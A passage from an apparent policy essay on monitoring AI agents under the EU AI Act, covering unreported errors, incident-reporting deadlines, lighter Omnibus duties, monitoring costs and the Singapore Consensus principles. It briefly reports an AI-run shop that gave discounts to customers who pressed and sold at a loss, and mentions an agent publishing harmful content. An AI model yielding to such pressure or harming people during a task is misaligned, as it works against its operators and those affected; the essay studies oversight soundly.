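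The missing data can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose 50 organisations use the same claims-screening agent and each makes the same number of decisions. In 40 of them, staff correct faults and report results to the provider, and 1 percent of decisions are wrong. In the other ten, nobody checks, so faults persist and 20 percent are wrong. The error rate across all 50 is 4.8 percent, but the provider calculates 1 percent because it only has results from the 40 that report.

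A provider that runs the agent on its own servers can collect some records directly. It can see that the agent rejected a claim, but the evidence that the claimant was eligible is probably in the agency's files. If a deployer that used to send monthly figures sends none for two months, the provider could treat this as a warning, ask for a named overseer, and pause the service if nobody replies. The Act doesn't expressly require this, but a provider could include it in its monitoring plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for these plans by 2 September 2027.

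Incident reporting has a similar weakness. A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. The limit is ten days if the incident may have caused a death and two days for a widespread infringement, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains. Each period starts only when someone becomes aware of the incident, so it may never start if nobody monitors the deployment. An organisation can therefore miss an incident without missing a reporting deadline. It may have broken its duty to monitor, but the regulator receives no report that would prompt it to investigate.

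Under the Act, a deployer that cannot reach the provider takes over the provider's reporting duties. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* says that under the Commission's draft guidance, a provider counts as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours. The Act has no equivalent rule requiring the provider to take over oversight when the deployer stops answering, even though an unresponsive deployer is the more likely failure in an unwatched deployment.

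### Stricter duties or lighter ones

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight is a poor fit for systems designed to operate largely without humans. They argue that it treats an AI system as a fixed product whose risks stay fairly stable after launch, while an agent's risks depend on the tools and surroundings it has at the time. They also think regulators lack suitable means to monitor agents in use and intervene when necessary.

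One example is an office shop that Anthropic had its model Claude run for a month. The agent handled many tasks well, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and lost money overall. A later version at the Wall Street Journal lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A test before launch might have missed these faults, since many of them emerged from weeks of dealing with customers.

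The example supports their claim that agents need monitoring while in use, but a stricter Article 14 would not have covered it, because running a snack shop is not a high-risk use. Most of their analysis concerns agents that are high-risk and use one of the most capable models. Better oversight rules for that group would help the benefits agency's claimants but would add no duties for the hobbyist or the logistics firm.

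When EU lawmakers passed the Omnibus, they said lighter duties were justified because late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Stakeholders had also told them that strict training duties did not suit every organisation. The lawmakers dropped plans for a compulsory monitoring template so that providers could design their own. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists rules on data protection, cybersecurity, online services and product liability that can apply to providers of agents alongside the AI Act.

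The lawmakers' reasons support a delay better than a permanent exemption, since standards will eventually arrive. A more lasting objection to requiring monitoring is the cost of staff time. Suppose the law required a company with 1,000 low-risk agents to have a trained employee spend an hour a month on each, at €40 an hour. The company would pay €480,000 a year. If the average agent caused €100 of harm a year, monitoring would cost nearly five times as much as it could save.

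The objection is much weaker against a duty that providers can build into the product. If each agent's access lapsed every three months unless someone renewed it, and each renewal took two minutes, the same company would spend about €5,300 a year, plus the cost of any accidental lapses. Such a rule could cover ordinary office agents without treating each one like a benefits system. It would help less with the hobbyist's blog, which could publish a harmful article on its first day.

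### Ten principles from Singapore

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) followed a conference that Singapore organised in May 2026. It sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, based on the properties an agent should have whatever its use. The principles include least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), traceable identity, monitoring during operation, the ability to interrupt an agent, and human oversight.

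Some of these safeguards would protect people even if the deployer lost interest. Least privilege limits what the agent can do from setup onwards. A traceable identity would have given Shambaugh a way to reach MJ Rathbun's operator. But human oversight and interruptibility have the same weakness as Article 14, because someone has to be there to use them.

Bengio and colleagues also assign responsibility to parties beyond the deployer and provider, including cloud platforms and open-source projects. These parties could reach the hobbyist in Lyon. An open-source project could ship its agent with narrow permissions by default, and a hosting company could require a contact address, whether or not the user counts as a deployer under EU law.

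But the principles are voluntary. The Consensus describes itself as a scientific agreement, not a policy document, and no regulator or fines enforce it. It acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. It also describes the supporting evidence as uneven, with methods for groups of interacting agents among the least developed.
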